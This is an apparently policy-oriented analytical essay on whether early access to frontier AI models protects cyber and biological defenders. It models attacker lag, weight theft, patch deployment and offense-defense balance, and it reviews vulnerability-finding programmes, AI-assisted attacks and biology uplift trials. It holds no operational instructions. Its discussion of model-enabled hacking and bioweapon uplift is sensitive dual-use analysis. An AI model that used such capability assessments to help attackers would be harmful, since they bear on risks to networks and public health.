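The danger to a particular network depends on whether the attackers' model is good enough to break into it, rather than on how far that model is behind the frontier. If the best model reaches that level in April and attackers are always six months behind, they can break in from October onward, however much the best model has improved since.

This can happen suddenly. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time it tried to break into AISI's hardest test network. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, broke in at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra then lowered the median to $168. An attacker four months behind the frontier in September could not have broken in. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one as good as GPT-6 Astra will appear between January and April 2027, and the lag will then no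 longer protect networks like this one.

A constant lag can protect defenders if they use the better model to raise the threshold in time. Suppose a frontier model finds every flaw that the attackers' model will find six months later, and defenders repair each one within five months. Every flaw would be fixed before attackers could find it, even as their models improved. In practice, defenders may not repair every flaw in time, and the threshold never rises for equipment that nobody can patch.

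Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities in benign hands. That is right for abilities open models already have. Restricting abilities that only GPT-6 Astra or its successors have can still gain a few months, and the next such ability will start a new window.

### A worked example

If trusted partners start using a model on day 0, the developer releases it to the public on day 90, and an equally capable open-weight model appears 120 days after that, the partners have a defender's window of 90 + 120 = 210 days. This assumes that safeguards hold throughout and that attackers start using the open model as soon as it appears. The 90 and 120 days are also assumptions, though 120 days is close to Epoch's figure of four months for the general lag.

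Defenders outside the partner programme can't start until day 90, so their window is only 120 days. The table shows how both windows change.

| Assumption changed | Attackers get an equal model | Window for trusted partners | Window for other defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 210 | 210 days | 120 days |
| A state steals the weights on day 30 | Day 30, for the thief only | 30 days against the thief | None against the thief |
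| Safeguards fail on day 100 | Day 100, for those who know how | 100 days | 10 days |
| Public release on day 30, open model 120 days later | Day 150 | 150 days | 120 days |
| Public release on day 30, open model still on day 210 | Day 210 | 210 days | 180 days |

If someone steals a model's weights, the window against a gang that is waiting for an open-weight model is still 210 days, unless the thief publishes or sells the stolen weights. A hospital and a defence ministry, which face different attackers, can therefore have very different windows on the same day.

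The last two rows differ in why the open model is late. If its developers can't distil the frontier model until its public release, releasing 60 days earlier brings the open model forward by 60 days, so partners lose that time and other defenders gain nothing. If the open developers work independently, they finish on day 210 anyway, and early release gives other defenders 60 more days. The real case is probably somewhere between these two, and where it falls matters a good deal to whether a government should ask a developer to delay.

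Claude Mythos Preview offers a rough real-world comparison. Anthropic announced it and its partner programme on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 around 28 August, about 143 days later. If the two models are equal, as Anthropic's exploit tests suggest, the partners' lead over ordinary attackers ended then. If the lag in cyber capability was really six to seven months, the lead lasted until October or November. In either case, a partner that spent its first two months on contracts and installation lost much of that lead.

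### What chip controls and better security can add

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to train a comparable model and run many copies of it. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. This is one executive's opinion, and GLM-5.3 appeared two months later.

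The compute estimates are better evidence, but they can support either side. Chinese developers seem to have trained their models with far less computing than the leading American developers used, and still ended up only months behind. This could mean that the chip controls do little, or that the gap would have disappeared without them. Nobody has measured what the lag would have been with unrestricted chips.

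In the worked example, chip controls that delayed the open model by another 60 days would lengthen the partners' window from 210 days to 270. If a state had already stolen a model, the controls would only limit how many copies it could run at once. They would do little to stop criminals from using an open model after its release. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, amounts that anyone can spend on rented servers. A chip shortage also makes theft and distillation more attractive, because both save the cost of discovering how to build the model. Chip controls therefore work best alongside strong security and measures against distillation, such as those in NSPM-11.

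Better security protects a lead against theft. One simple measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it in under three days at 100 megabits per second, but would need about 260 days at 1 megabit per second, which leaves much more time for someone to notice. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying out a disk, and it would have to apply everywhere the weights are stored. NSPM-11 makes that harder because its rule against companies switching models off encourages agencies to keep their own copies.

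Security can't extend the window beyond the day when an attacker can get the capability another way. If it delayed the theft in the example from day 30 to day 300, defenders would gain 180 days against that state rather than 270, because the state could download the open-weight model on day 210.

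## Does earlier access make computer systems safer?

Early access to frontier models has helped defenders find thousands of real flaws and repair some of them, but nobody has shown that it has reduced successful attacks. This head start helps only if repairs reach the machines attackers would have targeted. AI has greatly sped up the search for flaws, but most of the later steps still depend on busy people.

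### From a flaw to an installed patch

Finding a serious software flaw used to take an expert a long time. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a start-up founder with a hobbyist's interest in security, gave GPT-5.6 Sol code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others at least as bad. Within two hours, the model found one that could let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, issued a patch. Justicz spent about $5,000 in all to find several exploits.

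Someone then has to confirm that a reported flaw is real and matters. Evaluating a single report can take hours or days, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), written for maintainers of open-source cloud software. Many AI-assisted reports describe attacks that work only for someone who already controls the machine. A model can do part of the checking by building a working exploit, as it did for FreeBSD, but the maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the result.

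Better bug reports don't necessarily mean less work for software maintainers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which stopped paying rewards for bug reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says that the junk reports then stopped coming and the share of genuine reports rose above its 2024 level. Stenberg expected this "avalanche" of good reports to overload maintainers even more, because each one needs work.

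Organisations write patches faster when they own the code. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some open-source maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were mostly fixing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) describes AI tools as good enough to help overstretched maintainers with analysis and repairs, but not foolproof. Someone has to test each patch, because a bad one can break a system or introduce a new flaw.

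After developers write a patch, they have to distribute it, and the people who run the software have to install it. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Customers get safer software but also have more patches to test.

Installing a patch is often the slowest step. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed companies that run IT systems for other organisations and found that 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) adds that 43% had carried out no security assessment for a year. Some providers may have to let software install patches without human approval, even though an update could take the system down. Disconnecting a system is another option. Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026) reported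 that several EU governments took their websites offline this autumn to keep attackers from using a flaw in PHP, a common web programming language.

There may be no patch for old equipment. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects attackers to concentrate on legacy software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them. If a model finds another hundred flaws in such equipment, the owner has more reason to replace it but still needs the money to do so.

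### Why better tools can help attackers first

Even if defenders immediately repaired every flaw they found, giving both sides a better AI model could make computer systems less safe for a while. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit flaws the defender has not found. In both, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. A better AI model has a similar effect to more investment, because each side can search more code for the same money.

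Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability x, and the two searches are independent. Defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. Attackers find 100x flaws on average, and defenders miss a fraction 1−x of those, so attackers can use 100x(1−x) flaws on average.

| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Flaws attackers find | Of those, flaws defenders have fixed | Flaws attackers can use |
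|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |

When both sides find few flaws, almost everything an attacker discovers is new to the defenders, but when both find nearly all of them, the attacker mostly rediscovers flaws that defenders have already fixed. The turning point in this example is at 0.5.

Early access raises defenders' chance of finding each flaw before it raises attackers' chance. If defenders find half of the 100 flaws while attackers still find a fifth, the number attackers can use falls from 16 to 10 (100 × 0.2 × 0.5). Once attackers also find half, they can use 25, the same number as if both sides had received the model together. In this example, the head start has a lasting benefit only if defenders use it to search more thoroughly than attackers later will.

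The example leaves out another benefit of a head start for real defenders. Repairs take time, so without a head start, attackers could use all 50 of the flaws they found until the first patches arrived. The example also treats all flaws as equally dangerous and assumes that nobody writes new code, which would add new flaws. It ignores stolen passwords and flaws that are already public. One usable flaw also does not always let an attacker in, because a well-run network has other barriers behind the first.

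The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently also matters, because defenders would fix more of what attackers discover if both sides tended to find the same flaws. Echo, a software security company, gave the same three open-source packages to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that all three models flagged only one of the 121 potential issues. In one package, GLM-5.3 found six issues that passed automated checks and that the other two models had missed. Its searches cost about $22 in total, compared with $303 for Mythos 5.1. A defender with the strongest model could therefore miss a flaw that an attacker finds with a free one. However, each model ran only once, and a second run of the same model might also have found different flaws.

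Older work by the security researcher Katie Moussouris supports the same conclusion. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported that in her model, attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. If this means that defenders find 9% of the flaws attackers know about, x would be about 0.09, well within the range where equal improvement helps attackers. Frontier models have probably raised that figure, but nobody can measure it directly because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

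The turning point will also come at different times for different organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind in security. A browser maker may soon fix most of what attackers can find, while for a small manufacturer with old software, every improvement in AI still helps attackers more than it helps the company.

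### What the programmes have found and repaired

#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview to search their own software, and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with it. By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

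Its figures for open-source software are more useful because they follow the flaws through several steps:

| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that security firms or Anthropic then assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Assessed flaws confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
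| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 |

The 530 include unchecked flaws because some maintainers asked for the model's raw findings. About 91% of the assessed flaws were real, so false alarms were not the main obstacle. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and people had not yet assessed about 4,450 others. The update came only six weeks after the project's announcement, and researchers conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released unannounced.

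In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the small number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders can't check its totals while it does so.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months. Anthropic claimed that maintainers had fixed 421 findings in their projects' code, but the entries in its lists did not add up to that number, and the lists disagreed with one another. VulnCheck's reviewer suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had checked it too little, though he still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. The 421 repairs may be real, since many fixes never get an entry in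 a public catalogue, but they are less certain than the 75 that Anthropic described in May. The total also does not show how many users have installed the fixes.

#### Daybreak and the European agencies

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders access to the company's cyber models. Its Blue tier is for defensive work, and the more restricted Red tier also allows offensive research. Fernholz reported that a new model for the Red tier had found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel and 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and that OpenAI had used it to prepare patches for Linux. Without a count of confirmed flaws or accepted patches, the 948 potential issues are comparable to Glasswing's 23,019, not its 1,587.

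European agencies have reported smaller results that are easier to follow. ENISA used Daybreak to examine an EU project's code and found four flaws, all of which now have fixes. The worst was in an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker could reuse one to reset the password and take over the account (Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*). The EU had requested access to OpenAI's models for months before getting it.

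ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' own networks, also used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. According to OpenAI, software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. The maintainers therefore spent little time on false alarms. The confirmation rate doesn't show how many flaws the models missed, which is what matters in Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. OpenAI's summary also gives no number for the issues that maintainers had repaired.

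Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, came closest to showing that such work stopped real attacks. With help from OpenAI's models, it found six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real devices, so the results were only partly due to the models. The fixes protect only routers whose owners have installed them.

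#### The British pilots

In weekly hackathons over a month, teams from nine British government organisations used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own public code. They found 407, at a cost of £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. One weakness let anyone run commands on a department's automated system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The UK Government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* states that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Other protections had already made some of them harmless. Infosecurity Magazine's account of a minister's speech said that the government had patched the "over 400" flaws, a claim that does not appear in the case study.

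The hackathon participants found that how they organised the work mattered more than which leading model they used. One team had a chain of AI agents question each finding before a person checked every line. Another gave the model leads from traditional scanning tools. Both methods helped because agents produced findings much faster than people could check them. Mozilla's results suggest that the model matters too, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The hackathons covered only public code that had already passed a security review, so they can't show how much a stronger model would help with an old, secret system.

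In October Narayan, the AI minister, cited a cut in repair time from 50 days to eight when introducing plans for more scanning with frontier models. That improvement came from a monitoring service, not from frontier models, and the UK Government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%* had announced it in February, before Mythos Preview. The service uses commercial and in-house scanners to check the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies. When it finds a weakness, it tells the organisation how to fix it and follows up until the work is done.

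The 50 and eight days are median times from alert to repair for weaknesses in domain names, the addresses that lead people to a website. For other weaknesses, the median fell from 53 days to 32. That is still a large improvement, and it came mainly from telling the right person what to do and checking that they did it.

The American clearinghouse for software flaws could do similar work on a larger scale and spare maintainers duplicate reports. But if it forwards more findings without money for repairs, it will lengthen the maintainers' backlog. Its usefulness would depend on how many flaws are repaired and what share of affected machines receive the patch, not on how many reports it handles.

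### What attackers did in the same months

Attackers have so far made little visible use of flaws that defenders found with AI. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%). Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, notes that this rate is about the same as for flaws in general. Glasswing's findings had led to 126 entries in the public catalogue of flaws, with one confirmed attack. Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" (The Next Web).

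His count is good evidence of what happens after defenders publish a flaw, but it can't measure what attackers find for themselves. A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw has no reason to disclose it. The low rate also means most patches fix flaws nobody was going to attack. At a rate of 1.3%, attackers would have gone on to use about one of the 75 serious flaws patched by May. This estimate is rough because attackers prefer serious flaws and stronger models could make many more of them worth exploiting. One flaw in common software can also lead to thousands of break-ins, so fixing even one that attackers would have used may be very valuable.

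Attackers are getting faster. Among flaws with confirmed attacks, the median time from publication to the first attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Attackers exploited about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of publication, when ordinary patching could not have helped. AI may explain part of the change, but these figures aren't enough to separate its effect from those of other tools or more aggressive criminals.

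The clearest official case is an attack that the European Commission detected on 22 October. A spokesperson called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool (Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026)). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, which uses AI to test systems by attacking them. The original version stopped being publicly available in October after reports of misuse, but copies can still be found. CERT-EU has seen similar activity against other EU bodies and expects more attackers to adopt the tool.

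The Commission took several applications offline. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. Politico reported that the attack lasted at least ten days and affected translation, expenses and payroll systems, but the spokesperson would not confirm this (Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026)).

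ENISA and CERT-EU had been using advanced models since July to monitor the EU institutions continuously. Early access evidently didn't keep these attackers out, but it may have helped CERT-EU notice them or limit the damage. The Commission refused to say whether it had used AI in its defence. Its attackers apparently didn't need a restricted model, which fits the view that many organisations are still vulnerable to tools anyone can download.

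Other attacks that autumn hit supermarket refrigeration in at least nine European countries and blood banks in France and elsewhere. ENISA's director mentioned them while warning about AI, but this doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

A broader measure would have to compare the harm attackers cause with the harm they would have caused without early access for defenders. Aspen Digital tried to track threats, weaknesses and consequences across the field and concluded that defenders may finally be gaining momentum, especially in software security. But its analysis can't separate the effect of early access from that of years of other work on safer software.

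### How many systems defenders can patch in time

A longer head start lets owners patch more systems before attackers catch up. Suppose trusted partners have 210 days before attackers get an equal model, as in the earlier example. If they take 60 days to find the flaws and write patches, 150 days remain for installation. If owners then patch half of the remaining systems every 50 days, the share still exposed falls to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%. A 110-day head start leaves 50 days for installation, so half the systems are still exposed when attackers get the model.

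In general, the exposed share is

0.5^((window − days to find and fix) ÷ days to patch half the remaining systems).

The inputs are assumptions, but 50 days is close to the 53-day median in British public bodies before their monitoring service began. ENISA's survey implies slower patching. If 45% of providers still haven't patched after 90 days, and they patch at a steady rate, half will have patched after about 78 days. The survey counted providers rather than machines, so the comparison is rough.

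| Assumption | Exposed after 210 days | Exposed after 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days to find and fix, then half patched every 50 days | 12.5% | 50% |
| Finding and fixing takes 30 days | 8% | 33% |
| Half patched every 78 days, as ENISA's survey suggests | 26% | 64% |
| Half patched every 32 days, the newer British median | 4% | 34% |
| One system in ten can never get a patch | 21% | 55% |

AI has mainly shortened the time it takes to find and fix vulnerabilities. Saving 30 days on that work helps exactly as much as lengthening the window by 30 days. Installing patches faster helps more when the window is long, because every system still unpatched benefits from the higher speed. Systems that can never be patched stay exposed however long the window is.

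The calculation is optimistic in assuming that attackers can't use the flaws before they get an equal model. A weaker model can sometimes turn a published patch into an exploit. For those flaws, attackers can start working on exploits on day 60, when every system is still exposed. Defenders can reduce this risk by distributing patches automatically and by preparing the owners of the most important systems before publication.

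### Whether the government needs to go first

If officials take the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and attackers still catch up on the same date, the partners' window falls from 210 days to 180. With the original assumptions, 19% of systems would then remain exposed at the end, compared with 12.5% if partners had received the model on the same day as officials.

Officials could avoid this loss by searching widely used software themselves during the first month and promptly reporting the flaws they find, assuming they don't keep some for their own use. But the code's owners would usually do this better, because they know which parts matter, can test a patch against the rest of the program and don't have to wait for an outsider's report. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the British departments all found flaws in their own software. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to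 Anthropic Mythos* reported that Glasswing's rules also let partners share what they learn with security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers outside the programme, so a private partner's head start can protect others too.

A period of exclusive government access would be easier to justify if it made a leak less likely. For example, officials might find a weakness in the safeguards or discover that a proposed partner was unsafe. Suppose that same-day access carried some risk of a leak that gave attackers the model on day 110, and that the 30-day wait removed this risk completely. The wait would raise the normal exposure from 12.5% to 19%, while a leak would raise it to 50%, so the wait would be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak without it was above about 17%. If the review removed only part of the risk, that chance would have to be higher. Nobody has published an estimate of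 this kind for a real model.

Some flaws, such as the recent ones in cryptography, do call for government involvement before they are more widely known. For that, officials need developers to report the flaws promptly, but they don't need exclusive use of the model.

Governments can add more at the later steps, where private defenders are slowest. They can pay maintainers to assess reports, replace old equipment in public hospitals and tell thousands of organisations which repair to do first. The British monitoring service told organisations which repairs to prioritise and cut the median repair time for ordinary weaknesses from 53 days to 32. If newly discovered flaws followed the same pattern, the faster repairs would protect as many systems in the 110-day example as another 33 days of early access. New flaws may be harder to fix than those the service's scanners look for, but the service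 achieved its results without using a frontier model or keeping one from private defenders.

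## Does the same reasoning hold for biological threats?

A lead of a few months gives defenders less protection against a biological attack than against a cyberattack, even if a frontier model is as good at biology as it is at finding software flaws. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy once it is written, but defences against disease are physical. A vaccine needs trials, factories and someone to give each injection, and cleaner indoor air needs equipment in every building.

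### What defenders can do in a few months

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took far longer to test and manufacture than to design. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled the vaccine's design two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, after about 340 days of testing and manufacturing. A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The researchers were quick because they had studied related viruses for years, so AI could save far more time on a disease like HIV, for which decades of work have produced no vaccine.

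In the earlier example, trusted partners had a model 210 days before attackers had an equal one. If they designed a vaccine on the first day and then took as long as Moderna did to get it authorised, authorisation would come about 130 days after attackers caught up. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to cut the process to 100 days. That would leave 110 days to deliver doses before attackers caught up, which would help more than any realistic extension of the lead.

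Defenders may not know which disease to prepare for. A software flaw is already in the code, and installing a patch stops every attacker from using it, but a new pathogen doesn't exist until someone makes it, and nobody can list the human body's weaknesses and repair them in advance. Researchers also usually prove that a vaccine works by comparing infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which they can't do when the disease isn't spreading. Before an outbreak, defenders can take candidate vaccines through early safety trials, build factories that can switch products, and stockpile drugs that work against several related viruses.

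Attackers also have slow physical work to do. Someone who gets a capable model can run a software exploit the same day, but making a biological weapon still takes materials, laboratory skill and time. This gives defenders more time than the gap between models alone would, though nobody can say how much more.

| Defence | What a better model could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
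| Vaccines and treatments | Choosing and designing candidates | Trials, production and delivery |
| Screening of DNA orders | Recognising dangerous sequences, including unfamiliar ones | Getting every supplier to screen |
| Outbreak detection | Spotting unusual patterns in samples and health records | Collecting samples, then confirming and acting on an alarm |
| Air filtration | Planning where equipment would help most | Making and installing the equipment |

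Screening is the defense most like a software patch, because a company that makes DNA to order can install better screening software quickly. Air filtration is slow to install, but it works against pathogens that nobody has identified yet.

### What AI adds for beginners

The best public evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a kind used in gene therapy.

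The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Neither group had protocols or human guidance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without), but the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the success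 rate or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because fewer did, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Participants also worked on separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether a beginner could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. There appears to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models.

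AI helps beginners much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised their accuracy on the computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners have trouble noticing such errors. Someone with training can correct them and so may gain more from the same model.

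### What developers say about newer models

Developers have been more worried by their own tests than the trial would suggest. OpenAI has treated some of its models as having "High" biological capability, a category that calls for stronger safeguards, since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
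- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, treated the model they share as having CB-1 capabilities, though the company admitted that it could not be fully confident. On a test of virology knowledge, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic judged that it did not reach CB-2. Biology experts who examined what it could add to a weapons effort gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. It rarely produced new ideas, and it presented guesses as real figures and was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors.

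A model that falls short of CB-2 can still be dangerous. In its June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These are a company's judgements of its own product, and some of the evidence is thin. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much the CB-2 decision depends on evaluations by people. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero. It would be irresponsible to carry out the plans to find out who was right. Anthropic's conclusions are still compatible with the trial, because they concern models a year newer and rest largely on what experts thought of the models' advice, not on what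 beginners did with it.

### What privileged access offers defenders

Governments can add more to testing for biological threats than for cyber threats. A company can check an exploit by running it on an isolated machine. To judge whether a model's biological advice is dangerous, testers need to know what held back past weapons programmes and what hostile states are working on now. Much of that is classified, so a developer may not know which answers to worry about. OpenAI has worked on biosecurity with CAISI, Britain's AISI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the public record does not show how often classified findings have changed a release.

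This expertise depends on keeping the people who have it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes an administration reviving biosecurity work years after cutting the departments responsible for it.

Researchers outside government need privileged access mainly because the ordinary safeguards block them. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so their questions can look like an attacker's. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology requests diverted to the less capable Opus 5 by about 85%, but the system still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Professional drug developers therefore could not rely on the public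 version. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers looser safeguards, including on its Mythos models.

OpenAI also vets organisations. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company asks applicants to describe their organisation and planned work before they can use its main models more freely. For the most advanced research it offers GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that it released to selected customers in April 2026. The following month it opened GPT-Rosalind to some American and allied government bodies and offered sponsored access to developers of defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early users:

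- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do, which could catch dangerous designs that match no known pathogen.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help it choose and test possible treatments.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes for medicines and other countermeasures.
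- CEPI has access for its work on faster vaccines, including for the Ebola outbreak then under way.

OpenAI described what these organisations hoped to do and reported no finished vaccine, treatment or screening system. That is unsurprising for a new programme, but it means biology has no count of finished defences to compare with Glasswing's count of patched flaws. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted in April that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large final tests of whether a medicine works.

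Anthropic has tested defensive use in a planning exercise. It gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, 16 hours to devise a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the AI model. A government facing an outbreak could therefore use biologists from neighbouring fields. But nobody carried out the plans, and a model that makes up for defenders' missing expertise might do the same for attackers.

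### Britain's biosecurity lab

Britain has gone furthest in building a public institution around this kind of access. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an independent non-profit laboratory with £100 million of government money. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that this consists of credits and model access, not cash. Credits can pay for a model to propose antibodies, but clinical trials need other funding. Reid (2026) reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the government also set aside a separate £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens.

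The laboratory has no results yet. The country's most tangible recent progress came from older investments. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* records that a Moderna factory for mRNA vaccines opened at Harwell in the year to July 2026. Such a factory can switch to a new vaccine quickly, which shortens a step that a better AI model cannot shorten. The government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) also list hospital metagenomics among its successes. Metagenomics reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so doctors can find a germ without knowing what to look for. A frontier model could help interpret the results, but only where a hospital has taken the sample.

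### How the balance depends on the attacker

A beginner working alone lacks practical skill more than information, and the 2025 trial suggests that AI did little to change that. The risk may be greater with newer models, but safeguards and DNA screening both work fairly well against someone without institutional support. A small group with scientific training is more worrying, because its members can catch a model's mistakes and may lack only one or two kinds of expertise that a model could supply. Keeping the most capable models from such a group probably does more good than keeping them from beginners.

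A state is the hardest actor to stop this way. US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes, and these programmes have their own scientists and laboratories. These states could also steal a model or adapt an open-weight one. Fear of getting caught may restrain them more than a model's refusals do. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or identifying who was behind an attack, as a form of deterrence.

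Within a year, early access can mainly help defenders improve screening software, analyze samples and choose vaccine candidates. Over five or ten years, defenders could gain much more from flexible factories, routine sampling and cleaner indoor air, some of which would work against any airborne disease. But governments can do most of that without a frontier model, and getting one a few weeks early hardly affects when they finish.

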